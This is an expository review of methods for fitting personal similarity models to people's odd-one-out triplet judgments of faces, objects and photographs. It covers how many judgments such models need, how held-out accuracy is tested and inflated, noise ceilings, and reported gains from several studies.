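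Actual users only say which item they prefer, and they make mistakes. For such answers, the theory gives the same pattern up to constant and logarithmic factors. One user alone needs on the order of d² comparisons, while each of K users fitted together needs on the order of d + d²/K, which is about d once there are at least as many users as dimensions. If M has rank r, each user needs only on the order of r comparisons. The proof of this result requires on the order of d² users, though Canal and colleagues believe that d would be enough.

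But the savings come from sharing one metric across people, and personalising similarity means varying that metric. The model assumes that people agree on which items are alike and differ only in what they like, which it represents with a personal ideal point. Odd-one-out choices involve no ideal point, so if everyone shared the matrix, the result would be the pooled model. Fitting a full matrix for each person would still need on the order of d² choices from that person.

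The same way of counting carries over. If a model has S shared numbers and q personal ones, each of K people has to provide enough information for about q + S/K numbers. Suppose each person's matrix is a shared matrix plus a personal mixture of four shared patterns. In 66 dimensions, these five matrices have 11,055 separate entries. With 1,000 people, that is about 11 numbers per person for the shared part and four for the personal part, compared with 2,211 for a separate matrix. Higashi's model follows the same logic, with a network in place of the patterns. The count gives only the minimum information needed, and Canal and colleagues' theorems don't cover models of this kind.

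The number of items is less of a problem for odd-one-out choices than for the preference model. In the preference model, each item provides only one distance, the one to the ideal point, so determining a full matrix in 66 dimensions takes at least 2,278 items, more than the 1,854 in THINGS. Odd-one-out choices compare pairs of items, and 70 items already form 2,415 pairs.

Sharing a metric can also make predictions worse if people differ. Canal and colleagues tested their model on 48 people who had each compared all pairs of 37 colours by preference, with each colour represented by three numbers. A shared metric predicted slightly better than separate ones with fewer than 20 pairs per person, but separate metrics did better with many more. Shrinkage avoids choosing between the two, because its pull towards the shared metric has less effect as a person gives more answers.

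### Choosing the triplets

With random triplets, many questions reveal little about the person. A system can instead choose each triplet in the light of the earlier answers. It keeps a collection of plausible personal weights, at first drawn from the prior, and computes the three probabilities for a candidate triplet under each set of weights. The expected information about the person is

$$I = H\big(\text{average of } P\big) - \text{average of } H(P)$$

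H is the uncertainty of a set of probabilities in bits, and the averages are over the plausible weights. The system asks about the triplet with the largest I, gives more importance to weights that made the answer likely, and repeats. The earlier figure of 0.28 bits is the value of I for the fire engine, the tomato and the van.

A question is useful only if plausible people would have different probabilities of giving each answer. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer is simpler, but it can select a question that teaches us nothing about the person. For example, with three identical white vans, each has a one-in-three chance of being picked as the odd one out, so the answer is as uncertain as it can be. But these probabilities are the same for people who sort by kind and people who sort by colour, so I is zero.

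Selecting informative triplets reduces the number of questions most when such triplets are rare. In the shrinkage example, if only one triplet in twenty sets colour against kind, about 125 random choices include only about six informative ones. A system that always found such triplets would need a twentieth of the questions. That is the best case when fitting a single personal number. When a fit has to determine many weights, a random triplet that is useless for one weight often helps with another, so the reduction is probably much smaller.

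The experiments on individual differences described here don't measure the saving with real people. Higashi reanalysed existing datasets, so nobody had chosen the questions to suit his model, and Mah and colleagues compared groups of people rather than ways of choosing questions. The calculation is manageable because a system can score a random sample of a few thousand triplets instead of all of them, and with four numbers per person it can cover the plausible values fairly densely.

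If the shared space lacks the distinction a person uses, however, the system will keep choosing triplets that test distinctions the person doesn't care about. A long run of triplets that set colour against kind may also make people notice the contrast and adopt a rule they wouldn't otherwise have used. And because the chosen triplets aren't typical of randomly drawn ones, researchers have to set some random triplets aside to test the fit.

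## How prediction of held-out judgments is tested

Personal weights nearly always predict the judgments they were fitted to more accurately than the pooled model does, because the weights are chosen to predict those judgments well. Researchers can test whether the weights predict other judgments only by holding some out, and the meaning of a good score depends on which ones they hold out.

| Items in the held-out triplets | What a good score shows |
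|---|---|
| Items the person judged during fitting, in new combinations | The model can fill in the person's missing judgments about a known set |
| Items new to the person but already used to build the shared space | The person's weights carry over to other items |
| Items new to the whole model | The model can predict the person's judgments of new photographs |

Suppose someone has judged a fire engine, a tomato and a van in many triplets. A new triplet with the fire engine, the van and a carrot contains a pair that the person has compared before. A flexible model could get it right by learning about that pair alone, without capturing that the person sorts by kind. If the triplet is a tractor, a lorry and a strawberry, none of which the person has judged, only a general weight on "vehicle" helps. But if the shared space was fitted to odd-one-out choices that included tractors, the tractor's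 embedding already reflects how people judge tractors. Testing with items that were not used in any fit to human judgments removes this advantage, and the network's mistakes about new photographs then also lower the model's score.

Andrews and colleagues ran the easiest and the hardest of these tests. They collected 24,060 judgments of 1,000 new triplets of faces from their main set, and 80,300 judgments covering all 27,720 possible triplets of 56 faces that the model had never seen.

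Holding out objects leaves many choices unusable when the triplets are random. If researchers divide the objects into two equal groups, only a quarter of random triplets fall entirely within one group. Of one person's 380 choices, about 48 could be used for fitting and 48 for testing, while the remaining 285 or so would mix the groups. With 80% of the objects in the fitting group, about 195 choices could be used for fitting but only three for testing. *Human alignment of neural network representations* could divide objects this way because it had 1.46 million choices from thousands of people. With one person, it is better to divide the objects before the session and draw every triplet from within one group.

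A model meant for new people also needs to be tested on people whose judgments were not used to train it. Higashi divided the participants into ten groups and predicted each group's judgments with a model trained on the other nine. He also used only the training groups for the pooled prediction, because including a person's own judgments in the average would have raised its correlation with that person's judgments by about 0.03 and made the individual gain look too small. Letting a person's held-out choices shape the shared space that the personal model builds on can make the gain look too large.

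### How scores become inflated

If a person answers the same triplet twice, both answers have to go on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. Suppose a flexible personal model correctly predicts 60% of new triplets but 86% of those it has effectively memorised. If a tenth of the test triplets are repeats from the fitting data, its score rises to 62.6%. The pooled model has not memorised this person's answers, so the extra 2.6 points look like a gain from personalisation.

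Fitting and test data can also overlap less obviously when researchers convert each odd-one-out choice into two comparisons and then split the comparisons at random, because one comparison from a choice may go into the fitting data and the other into the test data. Splitting by whole choices avoids this. If the test is meant to use new items, two photographs of the same fire engine should also stay on the same side of the split.

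Tuning on the test set also inflates measured accuracy. Researchers have to choose the penalty strength, matrix rank and network layer, and they may be tempted to keep whichever version does best on the held-out choices. If 20 equally good versions made independent errors on 100 choices, the best would on average score about 9 percentage points above its true accuracy. Real versions share many of their errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still be as large as the gain researchers hope to find. *Human alignment of neural network representations* chooses its penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting on some of the training data, scoring on the rest and repeating this with a different part held back each time. It uses the test choices only at the end.

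### What to compare a personal model with

Guessing gets one in three odd-one-out choices right. Beating it shows very little about personalisation, since the pooled model does so too.

Researchers mainly compare the personal model with the pooled model, in the same space and on the same held-out choices. For new items there may be no pooled judgments to average, so Higashi used a regression that predicts the average rating of a new face from its image. Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same number doesn't change accuracy, which depends only on whether the most probable answer was right. It does change scores based on the probability of each answer, so a personal model can improve those scores just by capturing how consistent the person is. To test whether the model has also captured what matters to the person, researchers can give the pooled model one personal multiplier too and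 see whether the personal model still scores better.

The person's own raw data are another useful comparison, because a model is unnecessary if simple counting predicts as well. With 30 items and 300 choices, each pair appears about twice, so researchers can count how often the person kept a pair together and use the counts to predict new triplets. With random triplets from all 1,854 THINGS objects, hardly any pair appears twice, so the counts are useless. In Higashi's analysis of 1,682 people's face arrangements, a person's earlier distances correlated at 0.314 with their held-out distances, compared with 0.295 for other people's average and 0.338 for the reweighting model.

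To test whether a fit is specific to one person, researchers can predict that person's judgments using someone else's weights. If the fit captures only what everyone shares, those weights will work about as well as the person's own. This test matters most when the starting point is a raw network embedding, which anyone's weights may improve. Andrews and colleagues ran it by randomly reassigning the judgments of the 56 new faces among the people who had made them, so that most predictions used the wrong person's mask. Accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%.

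The 8.9-point drop does not measure the gain from personalisation, because using another person's mask can be worse than using no mask. When Higashi predicted face arrangements, the average correlation was 0.352 with a person's own weights, 0.302 with the pooled prediction and 0.259 with other people's weights. Nearly half of the gap between the first and last figures came from the harm done by using the wrong person's weights. A personalised fit should therefore beat both another person's weights, to show that it is specific to the person, and the pooled model, to show that it is useful.

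### The majority ceiling

Suppose 60% of people sort by kind and always reject the tomato, while 40% sort by colour and always reject the van. A model that gives everyone the same answer does best by always answering "tomato", which is right 60% of the time. More data or computing power cannot raise that figure. A personal model can answer "tomato" for the first group and "van" for the second and be right every time.

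The ceiling would also be 60% if each person chose at random between the two answers in these proportions, but then a personal model couldn't exceed it. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by asking the same people again. If people consistently differ from each other, they would all repeat their answers, whereas only 52% would if they were choosing at random (0.6² + 0.4²).

To measure the ceiling, researchers collect many people's answers to the same triplets, find the share who gave the most common answer to each, and average those shares. Andrews and colleagues obtained 65.5%, plus or minus one percentage point, for 1,000 triplets with 22 to 25 answers each. Hebart and colleagues note that this method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because it always uses whichever answer happened to be most common in the sample. If a population is evenly split between two answers, the majority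 in a sample of 25 people will average 58%.

The problem grows as the number of answers falls. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports a fixed-reference task in which each of 1,218 triplets received four answers. All four agreed on 47% of the triplets, three agreed on 36%, and the answers split evenly on 17%. The paper counts the first two groups, 83% of the triplets, as consistent. This figure exaggerates the agreement, because four coin tosses would give a majority of at least three 62.5% of the time. The answers were clearly not random, though, since four coin tosses would all agree only 12.5% of the time, compared with 47% here.

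A personal model that scores above the majority ceiling must be using information about individuals, provided the ceiling comes from the same triplets and the test has no leaks. A model that scores below the ceiling may also be using such information. For example, if the ceiling is 67%, the pooled model gets 58% and the personal model gets 63%, the personal model is still five percentage points more accurate than the pooled one.

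### The person's own consistency

No model can predict answers that a person gives at random, so even a personal model's accuracy has a ceiling. Researchers estimate this ceiling by repeating triplets, because if the stimuli are the same, only noise within the person can explain a different answer. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, a study of perception, presented identical trials twice for the same reason.

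The best possible accuracy in predicting one person's choices can be higher than the rate at which they repeat their own answers. Suppose someone picks the tomato 90% of the time and the van 10% of the time. Two of their answers match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts the tomato is right 90% of the time. If the 86% from Hebart and colleagues is the plain share of matching answers, the best possible personal accuracy lies between 86% and 93%. It is 86% if people are certain about most triplets and choose at random on the rest, and 93% if they are equally unsure about all of them. Personalisation could therefore add at most 18 to 25 percentage points to the majority ceiling of about 68%. The true limit is probably lower, since memory may have raised the repeat rate.

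*Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) measured consistency more thoroughly, though for only three people. Each answered 2,000 random triplets of distorted images three times, in shuffled order so that they wouldn't notice the repeats. The study classed 9.2%, 9.8% and 11% of the triplets as hard and concluded that a model would get at least 10% of the answers wrong. The best personal spaces got about 15% wrong. They may have more room for improvement than these figures suggest, because if "hard" means that the person was guessing between two answers, a model would get half of the hard triplets right and the unavoidable error would be only about 5%.

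With ratings or arrangements, researchers often measure consistency by splitting a person's judgments in half and correlating the halves. A model can exceed this correlation without any mistake in the test. Suppose each half equals the person's true similarities plus independent noise, with variances V and E. Then

$$r(\text{half}, \text{other half}) = \frac{V}{V+E}, \qquad r(\text{truth}, \text{half}) = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+E}}$$

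Noise in both halves of the judgments lowers the correlation between them, but a perfect model has no noise of its own, so only noise in the test half lowers its score. In the face arrangements, the halves had a correlation of 0.309, which puts the limit for a perfect model at roughly 0.56. The reweighting model scored 0.338, above the split-half correlation but well below that limit. It can exceed the split-half correlation because it estimates only a few numbers from all of a person's judgments, which averages out much of the noise, and takes the rest of its information from other people.

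Even the square root is only an estimate. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* used it as the limit for predictions of individual brain scans, and the predictions exceeded it for 17.4% of the 1,012 combinations of person and task. Many of these cases came from the people with the least reliable scans, whose limits may have been too low by chance. Most involved tasks in sets of three related conditions, so the model had probably learned from something close to the test task.

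Personalisation also tends to help more when a person's judgments are consistent. When Higashi divided participants into four groups by the reliability of their face arrangements, the individual gain rose from 0.020 in the least reliable group to 0.053 in the most reliable. A small gain for one person may therefore mean that they judge like everyone else, or that they answer inconsistently.

### How certain a gain is

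If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n held-out choices has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a personalised model predicts 65% of 100 held-out choices correctly, the standard error of that score is 4.8 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 56% and 74%. If the pooled model scored 59% on a different 100 choices, the 6-point difference between the two models would be smaller than its standard error of 6.9 points.

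Testing both models on the same triplets reduces the error in the measured difference between them, because some triplets are easy for both and others are hard for both.

| | Pooled model right | Pooled model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal model right** | 50 | 15 |
| **Personal model wrong** | 9 | 26 |

The 76 choices on which both models were right or both were wrong don't affect the difference. It depends only on the other 24, which favour the personal model by 15 to 9. The standard error of the difference is

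$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{15 + 9 - \frac{6^2}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

where b and c are the two counts. Pairing has reduced the error from 6.9 to 4.9 points, but a gain of 6 points for one person is still compatible with no gain at all. At this rate of disagreement, it would take about 260 held-out choices for the gain to reach two standard errors, which is most of a typical contributor's 380.

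The average gain across 500 people with 100 held-out choices each is far more certain than one person's gain. If people's true gains average 6 points with a standard deviation of 5, combining that variation with the sampling error of 4.9 gives the measured gains a standard deviation of 7. The standard error of their average is then 7/√500, or 0.3 points. The calculation has to treat each person as one observation. With only five people, the variation in true gains would keep the standard error at or above 2.2 points, however many choices each person made.

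On the 56 new faces, Higashi found an average gain of 5.5 points across 598 people (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 6.1), but the model may not have helped everyone. His effect size implies that individual gains had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the gains were normally distributed, about a quarter of the people would have had a measured gain below zero, partly through sampling error. Because everyone judged the same 56 faces, the confidence interval accounts for variation from the choice of people but not from the choice of faces.

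Researchers can make a test more sensitive by concentrating on cases where the pooled model doesn't clearly favour one answer. For ratings, Higashi scored pairs of items whose average ratings were almost equal, so the pooled prediction was right about half the time. For odd-one-out choices, the equivalent would be triplets where the pooled model gives two answers nearly the same probability. Researchers have to use other people's data to select the triplets. The gain over the pooled model will be larger on these triplets than on random ones.

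Simulating participants can show whether a test that found no gain could have detected one. In the face arrangements, personal matrices improved the correlation over personal weights by only 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero. Higashi simulated participants who were as inconsistent as the real ones but whose judgments followed personal matrices. For them, the same analysis gave an improvement of 0.009, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.013, so inconsistent answers alone are unlikely to explain why the real data showed no clear gain.

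## How well personal spaces predict

The most direct test of personal weights on odd-one-out choices uses faces. Andrews and colleagues fitted their models to about 574,000 of the choices made by 1,645 online workers. They tested the models on 1,000 new triplets of the same 4,921 faces and on triplets of 56 new faces. The models predicted the following shares of the choices correctly.

| Model | New triplets of the same faces | Triplets of new faces |
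|---|---|---|
| Object-recognition network, unadjusted | 46.6% | 41.7% |
| Network trained to recognise age, gender and ethnicity, unadjusted | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| Pooled model, 72,000 choices | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| Pooled model, 574,000 choices | 62.0% | 57.5% |
| Personal masks added to the finished pooled model | 66.5% | 61.4% |
| Personal masks trained together with the network | 67.4% | 61.7% |

Personalising the pooled model improves its predictions by 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points for the same faces and about 4 points for new ones. At best, the masks remove about one in seven of the pooled model's errors. The personal model outperforms the object-recognition network by almost 21 points, but three-quarters of that improvement comes from learning what people in general look for in faces.

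Recording who made each choice takes almost no extra effort, and it improved predictions by five points, more than collecting eight times as many choices did. Raising the number of pooled choices from 72,000 to 574,000 improved the pooled model by 3.4 points on the same faces and 2.5 points on new ones.

The masks also pass the majority ceiling, which is 65.5% for the 1,000 triplets, give or take a point. Those trained with the network score about two points above it, and those added afterwards score one point above. These margins are narrow, but the ceiling is probably a slight overestimate. Higashi calculated a low estimate of 62.5%, which is how often he could predict a person's answer from the majority vote of about 23 other people who had judged the same triplet. This estimate is low because the majority among so few voters sometimes differs from the answer that most people would give.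 The true ceiling should lie between the two figures, so the masks very likely use information about individuals.

The personal models were slightly worse than the pooled model at predicting people's average judgments. For each pair of the 56 new faces, Andrews and colleagues computed how often people kept the pair together. The pooled model's similarities correlated at 0.86 with these frequencies, compared with 0.82 for the personal models, so the masks are better left out when only average judgments matter.

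### New people and few judgments

Andrews and colleagues tested predictions for people whose choices had helped train the models, while Higashi used the same data to test predictions for people he had left out of training. For 504 people who had each judged at least 60 triplets of the 56 faces, personalising the space with 20 of their triplets raised accuracy on their other triplets from 58.8% to 65.0%. Twenty triplets contain at most 60 of the 1,540 possible pairs, so the model could rarely rely on a pair the person had already compared. However, other people's choices about the same 56 faces had shaped the shared space.

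In a harder test without that advantage, Higashi estimated each person's numbers from their choices about the main set and computed the embeddings of the 56 faces from the photographs alone. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.9% for 598 people, close to the rise from 57.5% to 61.7% that Andrews and colleagues found with a different model. This agreement makes it unlikely that the gain is specific to one method, but it is not a replication because both analyses use the same people and faces.

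On the 1,000 shared triplets, Higashi's model predicted 64.2% of answers correctly from about 130 of the person's own choices, compared with 62.5% for the vote of the other 23 people. A person's answers to other questions were therefore slightly more informative than other people's answers to the same question. The model's accuracy is still below the 65.5% ceiling, so it may not beat predicting the best single answer to each triplet for everyone.

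Much of the gain comes from the first few judgments. The table shows how much Higashi's reweighting model improves on the same model without individual differences. The gains for choices are in percentage points of accuracy, and the others are in units of correlation.

| Task | Smaller number of judgments | Gain | Larger number of judgments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices about 4,921 faces | 20 | 1.9 points | about 243 | 2.8 points |
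| Arrangements of faces | 5 trials | 0.026 | about 34 trials | 0.039 |
| Ratings of jokes | 20 | 0.039 | 50 | 0.056 |
| Ratings of artworks | 20 | 0.092 | 100 | 0.123 |

In every row, the smaller number gives two-thirds to three-quarters of the larger gain. Photographs were an exception, with a clear gain after 100 ratings but not after 20.

The early plateau may be due more to Higashi's model than to people. The model describes a person with four numbers, and once these are well estimated, further judgments improve it little. The masks of Andrews and colleagues have a separate value for each dimension and gained about twice as much on the same set of faces, although on different triplets and for people who had taken part in training. A model with more numbers per person might keep improving after several hundred choices, where Higashi's levels off.

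The people who arranged faces by how similar the faces' personalities seemed repeated the task later. Weights estimated from their first session raised the correlation with the later arrangements from 0.329 to 0.367. This gain of 0.038 is nearly as large as the gain of 0.043 on held-out trials from the first session (from 0.295 to 0.338), so the weights capture more than the mood or strategy of one session.

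The personal numbers were less stable than the predictions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, numbers estimated from two parts of the first session agreed at 0.77, and numbers estimated from different sessions agreed at 0.49. Part of the reason is probably that different combinations of numbers can produce nearly the same predictions. This instability is a reason to trust a personal model's predictions more than a description of the person based on its numbers.

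People can also describe in words some of what their weights capture. After the task, participants described how they had arranged the faces, and Higashi trained a model to estimate each person's weights from these descriptions. For people left out of training, the descriptions alone improved the correlation by 0.017 over the pooled prediction, about 40% of the gain from using their judgments. Descriptions are therefore useful when someone has time to write a sentence but not to arrange faces for half an hour.

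It is less clear whether a person's background could replace their judgments. Andrews and colleagues took people who had made at least 200 choices and trained a classifier to tell from a person's mask which of two groups they belonged to, such as American or Indian workers. Given one person from each group, the classifier ranked the two correctly 86% to 88% of the time for nationality and ancestry. Higashi, by contrast, could hardly predict region of ancestry from his four numbers per person. The masks contain more detail, but they also reflect how consistently someone answers, so the groups might differ in how carefully they did the task as well as in what they look for in a face. Either way, the classifier's success doesn't mean that nationality is enough to predict someone's mask.

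### Why the gain nearly disappears for some faces

Odd-one-out choices about faces don't always reveal useful individual differences. Higashi also analysed choices about 100 faces photographed under controlled conditions. After 20 triplets, personal weights improved accuracy by only 0.7 points for 1,219 people who saw still images and 0.9 points for 1,053 who saw moving 3D reconstructions. For the 56 faces, 20 triplets had improved it by 6.1 points.

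Higashi's explanation is that nearly everyone followed the consensus because the faces and the participants were both very uniform. This is convincing for another of his datasets, in which 60 people rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces. The average rating had a correlation of 0.777 with each person's ratings, and adding 500 ratings from the person raised it only to 0.778. But for the 100 controlled faces, the pooled prediction was right only 59% to 60% of the time. If people had followed a consensus, a pooled model should have done much better. It seems more likely that people found many of these triplets hard and answered inconsistently, or that they differed in ways the model couldn't represent.

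The choice of faces may matter more than the amount of agreement. Andrews and colleagues sampled their main set evenly from 56 groups defined by apparent age, gender and ethnicity. When faces differ in these obvious ways, one person can give most weight to age and another to gender, and a model can capture the difference by weighting each dimension separately for each person. When faces are more uniform, people have to choose between less obvious features, such as the shape of a jaw or a likeness to someone they know.

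The two experiments with face arrangements fit this explanation. In the experiment with White, Black and Asian faces, personal weights improved the correlation by 0.039 over a model without individual differences. In the other, 1,751 people arranged only White faces, and the weights improved it by 0.001. The faces may not be the only reason for this difference, because the second experiment used different people, who were less consistent (their split-half correlation was about 0.20, compared with 0.32). Having the same people judge a varied set and a uniform set would show whether the variety of faces explains the difference.

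For preferences, the gain from weights can also depend heavily on the sample of people. In ratings of 11,723 artworks by 553 people, weights raised the correlation by 0.123 after 100 ratings, the largest gain in Higashi's analysis. The gain was only 0.028 when 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks. It was still 0.093 when the first sample was reduced to 129 people with a similar number of ratings each. The pictures were the same, so the difference must come from the people or from how the studies recruited and questioned them.

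A large gain in one domain therefore can't be assumed to be a property of that domain. The 129 students also rated fashion and landscape photographs, and how much the weights helped predict a student's judgments of art had no detectable relationship to how much they helped with the other two, so a large gain in one domain doesn't identify people who always benefit from personalisation either.

### Weights against matrices

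Higashi compared personal weights with a more flexible model that gives each person a matrix for similarity judgments. The similarity results follow, with gains again in percentage points for choices and in correlation for arrangements.

| Similarity task | People | Judgments used for the personal fit | Weights over no individual differences | Matrix over weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, 56 faces | 504 | 20 triplets | +6.1 points | −0.9 points |
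| Choices, 4,921 faces | 1,283 | about 243 triplets | +2.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Choices, 100 still faces | 1,219 | 20 triplets | +0.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Choices, 100 moving faces | 1,053 | 20 triplets | +0.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Arrangements, faces of three races | 1,682 | 70% of trials | +0.039 | +0.002 |
| Arrangements, White faces | 1,751 | 70% of trials | +0.001 | +0.018 |

In three of the four rows for choices, the matrix made predictions worse. The matrix could have reproduced the weights, so this is a sign of overfitting. The amount of data seems to matter. For the 4,921 faces, the matrix was 0.2 points worse than weights after 20 triplets and 0.3 points better after about 243. People may well combine dimensions in their own ways, but with data from a short session, the errors in estimating these combinations outweigh the benefit of including them.

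The arrangements of White faces are an exception. Weights barely changed the correlation there, while matrices raised it from 0.202 to 0.220. Matrices also did better than weights on the later session, in which most of the faces were new to the person. Doubling the personal numbers from four to eight raised the correlation further, to 0.228, so these people probably differed in ways that stretching the axes could not express. Higashi does not interpret this result. Perhaps impressions of personality from similar-looking faces depend on combinations of features, and people combine them differently.

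Higashi developed his set of models after analysing his first dataset and did not preregister the analysis, so the datasets he added later are the fairer test. The rows in which a matrix adds nothing are also less reassuring for someone fitting weights to a frozen network, because the network's dimensions can't adapt to how people differ.

The kind of dimensions the weights act on also matters. When Higashi allowed only non-negative values in the embeddings, as the method behind the nameable THINGS dimensions does, the correlation fell by 0.02 to 0.03 in both arrangement experiments. This is at least half of the gain from personal weights for the faces of three races. Restricting a space so that people can name its dimensions may therefore remove a good part of the benefit of personalising it, at least for impressions of faces.

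The more flexible model has a clearer advantage for some preferences than for others. After 100 ratings, it improved on positive weights by 0.021 for artworks and 0.020 for one collection of photographs, but only 0.003 for another. For attractiveness of faces and for jokes, the improvement was at most 0.007.

For ratings, the flexible model differs only in allowing negative weights, so it can describe people who reverse a common preference. Most people in the artwork study preferred figurative works, and 28% were on the other side of the main direction along which people differed. Such reversals don't change odd-one-out choices, so negative weights don't offer this advantage for similarity.

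### Photographs and everyday objects

Results for faces may not apply to photographs of ordinary scenes, which differ from one another in many more ways than faces do. Chong and colleagues tested personal weights on such photographs, though with only eight people. They fitted the weights to 80 of the 100 arranged photographs and tested them on the other 20, repeating this until every photograph had been in the test set. They did this for ten random divisions of the photographs.

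Personalising DreamSim raised its average correlation with a person's own arrangement from 0.245 to 0.314. The correlation improved for all eight people, which gives the lowest p-value possible in the study's significance test (p = 0.008), so there is little doubt that the fitting helped these participants. The test pairs contained only photographs left out of the fit, so the improvement also carries over to new images.

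The improvement of 0.069 is larger than the 0.043 for face arrangements, but the two were measured against different baselines. Higashi compared his model with a prediction from other people's arrangements of the same faces. Chong and colleagues compared theirs with DreamSim, a network trained on other people's choices about computer-generated images in a different task. If all eight people gave more weight to a scene's subject than DreamSim does, fitting the model to each person would correct this and improve all eight predictions, even if the eight judged exactly alike. Only the improvement beyond such a shared correction reflects differences between individuals.

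There is some evidence that the weights capture individual differences. Pairs of participants who arranged the photographs more alike also tended to have more similar personalised models, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 28 pairs. The original DreamSim can't reproduce this pattern because it gives everyone the same similarities. But the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement is individual. To find out, researchers could fit one set of weights to seven people's arrangements and use it to predict the eighth's. If this shared set reached 0.30, for instance, only 0.014 of the improvement would come from personalisation.

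Chong and colleagues then used the weights to estimate how each person would judge the roughly 9,000 photographs from the brain scanner. They adjusted a model that predicts the person's brain activity so that it fit these estimates. Two photographs count as similar in this model if it predicts similar activity for them. The adjusted model's similarities correlated at 0.377 with the person's arrangement, compared with 0.287 when the same adjustment used the original DreamSim. Personal weights fitted to a small set can therefore be useful for a much larger one, though this comparison has the same baseline problem.

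Colón and Rogers (2025), in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, built a separate space for each person from only that person's choices. This was feasible because they used only 32 computer-generated images in each domain. The images varied in five attributes with two values each. The objects, for example, were vehicles or furniture, large or small, old or modern, in the city or the country, and shown by day or in the evening. 41 people judged faces, 39 judged places and 47 judged objects in a fixed-reference task that lasted about half an hour.

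Each person answered 610 questions. Ten were attention checks, 300 were random triplets, and 300 came from a pool of 1,000 triplets shared by all participants. The last group included some repeats, so each person judged at most 500 different triplets. Colón and Rogers gave each of the 32 images five coordinates, or 160 numbers per person, and fitted these numbers to 80% of the person's triplets. Each answer is a choice between two options, so about 400 answers provide at most 400 bits, or 2.5 bits per coordinate.

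In all three domains, people's own spaces predicted their choices better than other people's spaces did. However, the triplets used to test people's own spaces had also helped to build them. The program fitted each space to 80% of a person's triplets, repeatedly checked its error on the other 20%, and kept the version with the lowest error. Colón and Rogers later tested the spaces on a random 20% of each person's triplets, but it is unclear whether this was the same 20%. If it was, the scores for people's own spaces are somewhat too high, because the test triplets had helped to select the space. If it was a new 20%, about four in five of the test triplets had been used to fit the coordinates, and the scores are probably much too high.

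The comparison also leaves out a pooled model, meaning a single space fitted to all 41 people's choices about faces. Another person's space reflects that person's accidental answers as well as their view of the images, so it may predict badly even if everyone judges alike. A pooled model would average out much of this noise and be a much stronger baseline. Without one, we can't tell how much fitting a space to one person improves prediction.

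Predicting a person's choices from other people's spaces avoids most of these problems, because those spaces were not fitted to the person's own answers. Colón and Rogers sorted people into groups with similar spaces, three for faces and two each for places and objects. For faces and objects, the spaces of other people in the same group predicted a person's choices better than spaces from other groups (p < 0.0001 for both). For places there was no clear difference (p = 0.21). The test is still slightly circular, because the choices it used may have helped determine the person's group.

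These results are evidence that people differ consistently, but not necessarily that they fall into separate types. Colón and Rogers chose the number of groups using a score that compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group. The score requires at least two groups, so this method would have divided the participants even if they varied continuously, as may have happened with places. The results for faces and objects are also consistent with continuous variation, because people who are close together on a continuous scale predict each other better than people who are far apart.

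For faces, Colón and Rogers fitted a space to each group's choices and tried to predict the attributes of four images from the positions of the other 28. In one group's space, they predicted race, gender and age correctly at least 99% of the time, but place and time of day only slightly better than chance. In another's, they predicted place correctly 91% of the time and time of day 82%, but gender and age only at chance. People in the second group apparently judged the whole photograph rather than just the person in it. Personalisation could be very useful for them, because a pooled model fitted mostly to the first group would hardly represent the background.

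For objects, both groups' spaces predicted type and size almost perfectly, yet people still matched their own group better. Both can be true because the predictions measure whether an attribute is present in a space, not how much it counts. One person may count the difference between vehicles and furniture three times as much as size, and another may do the opposite, but both their spaces can predict type and size perfectly. Personal weights would distinguish these two people and, with the five attributes as dimensions, would take five numbers per person instead of 160. Testing on choices kept out of every stage of the fit could then show whether personal weights predict better than one set of weights for everyone.
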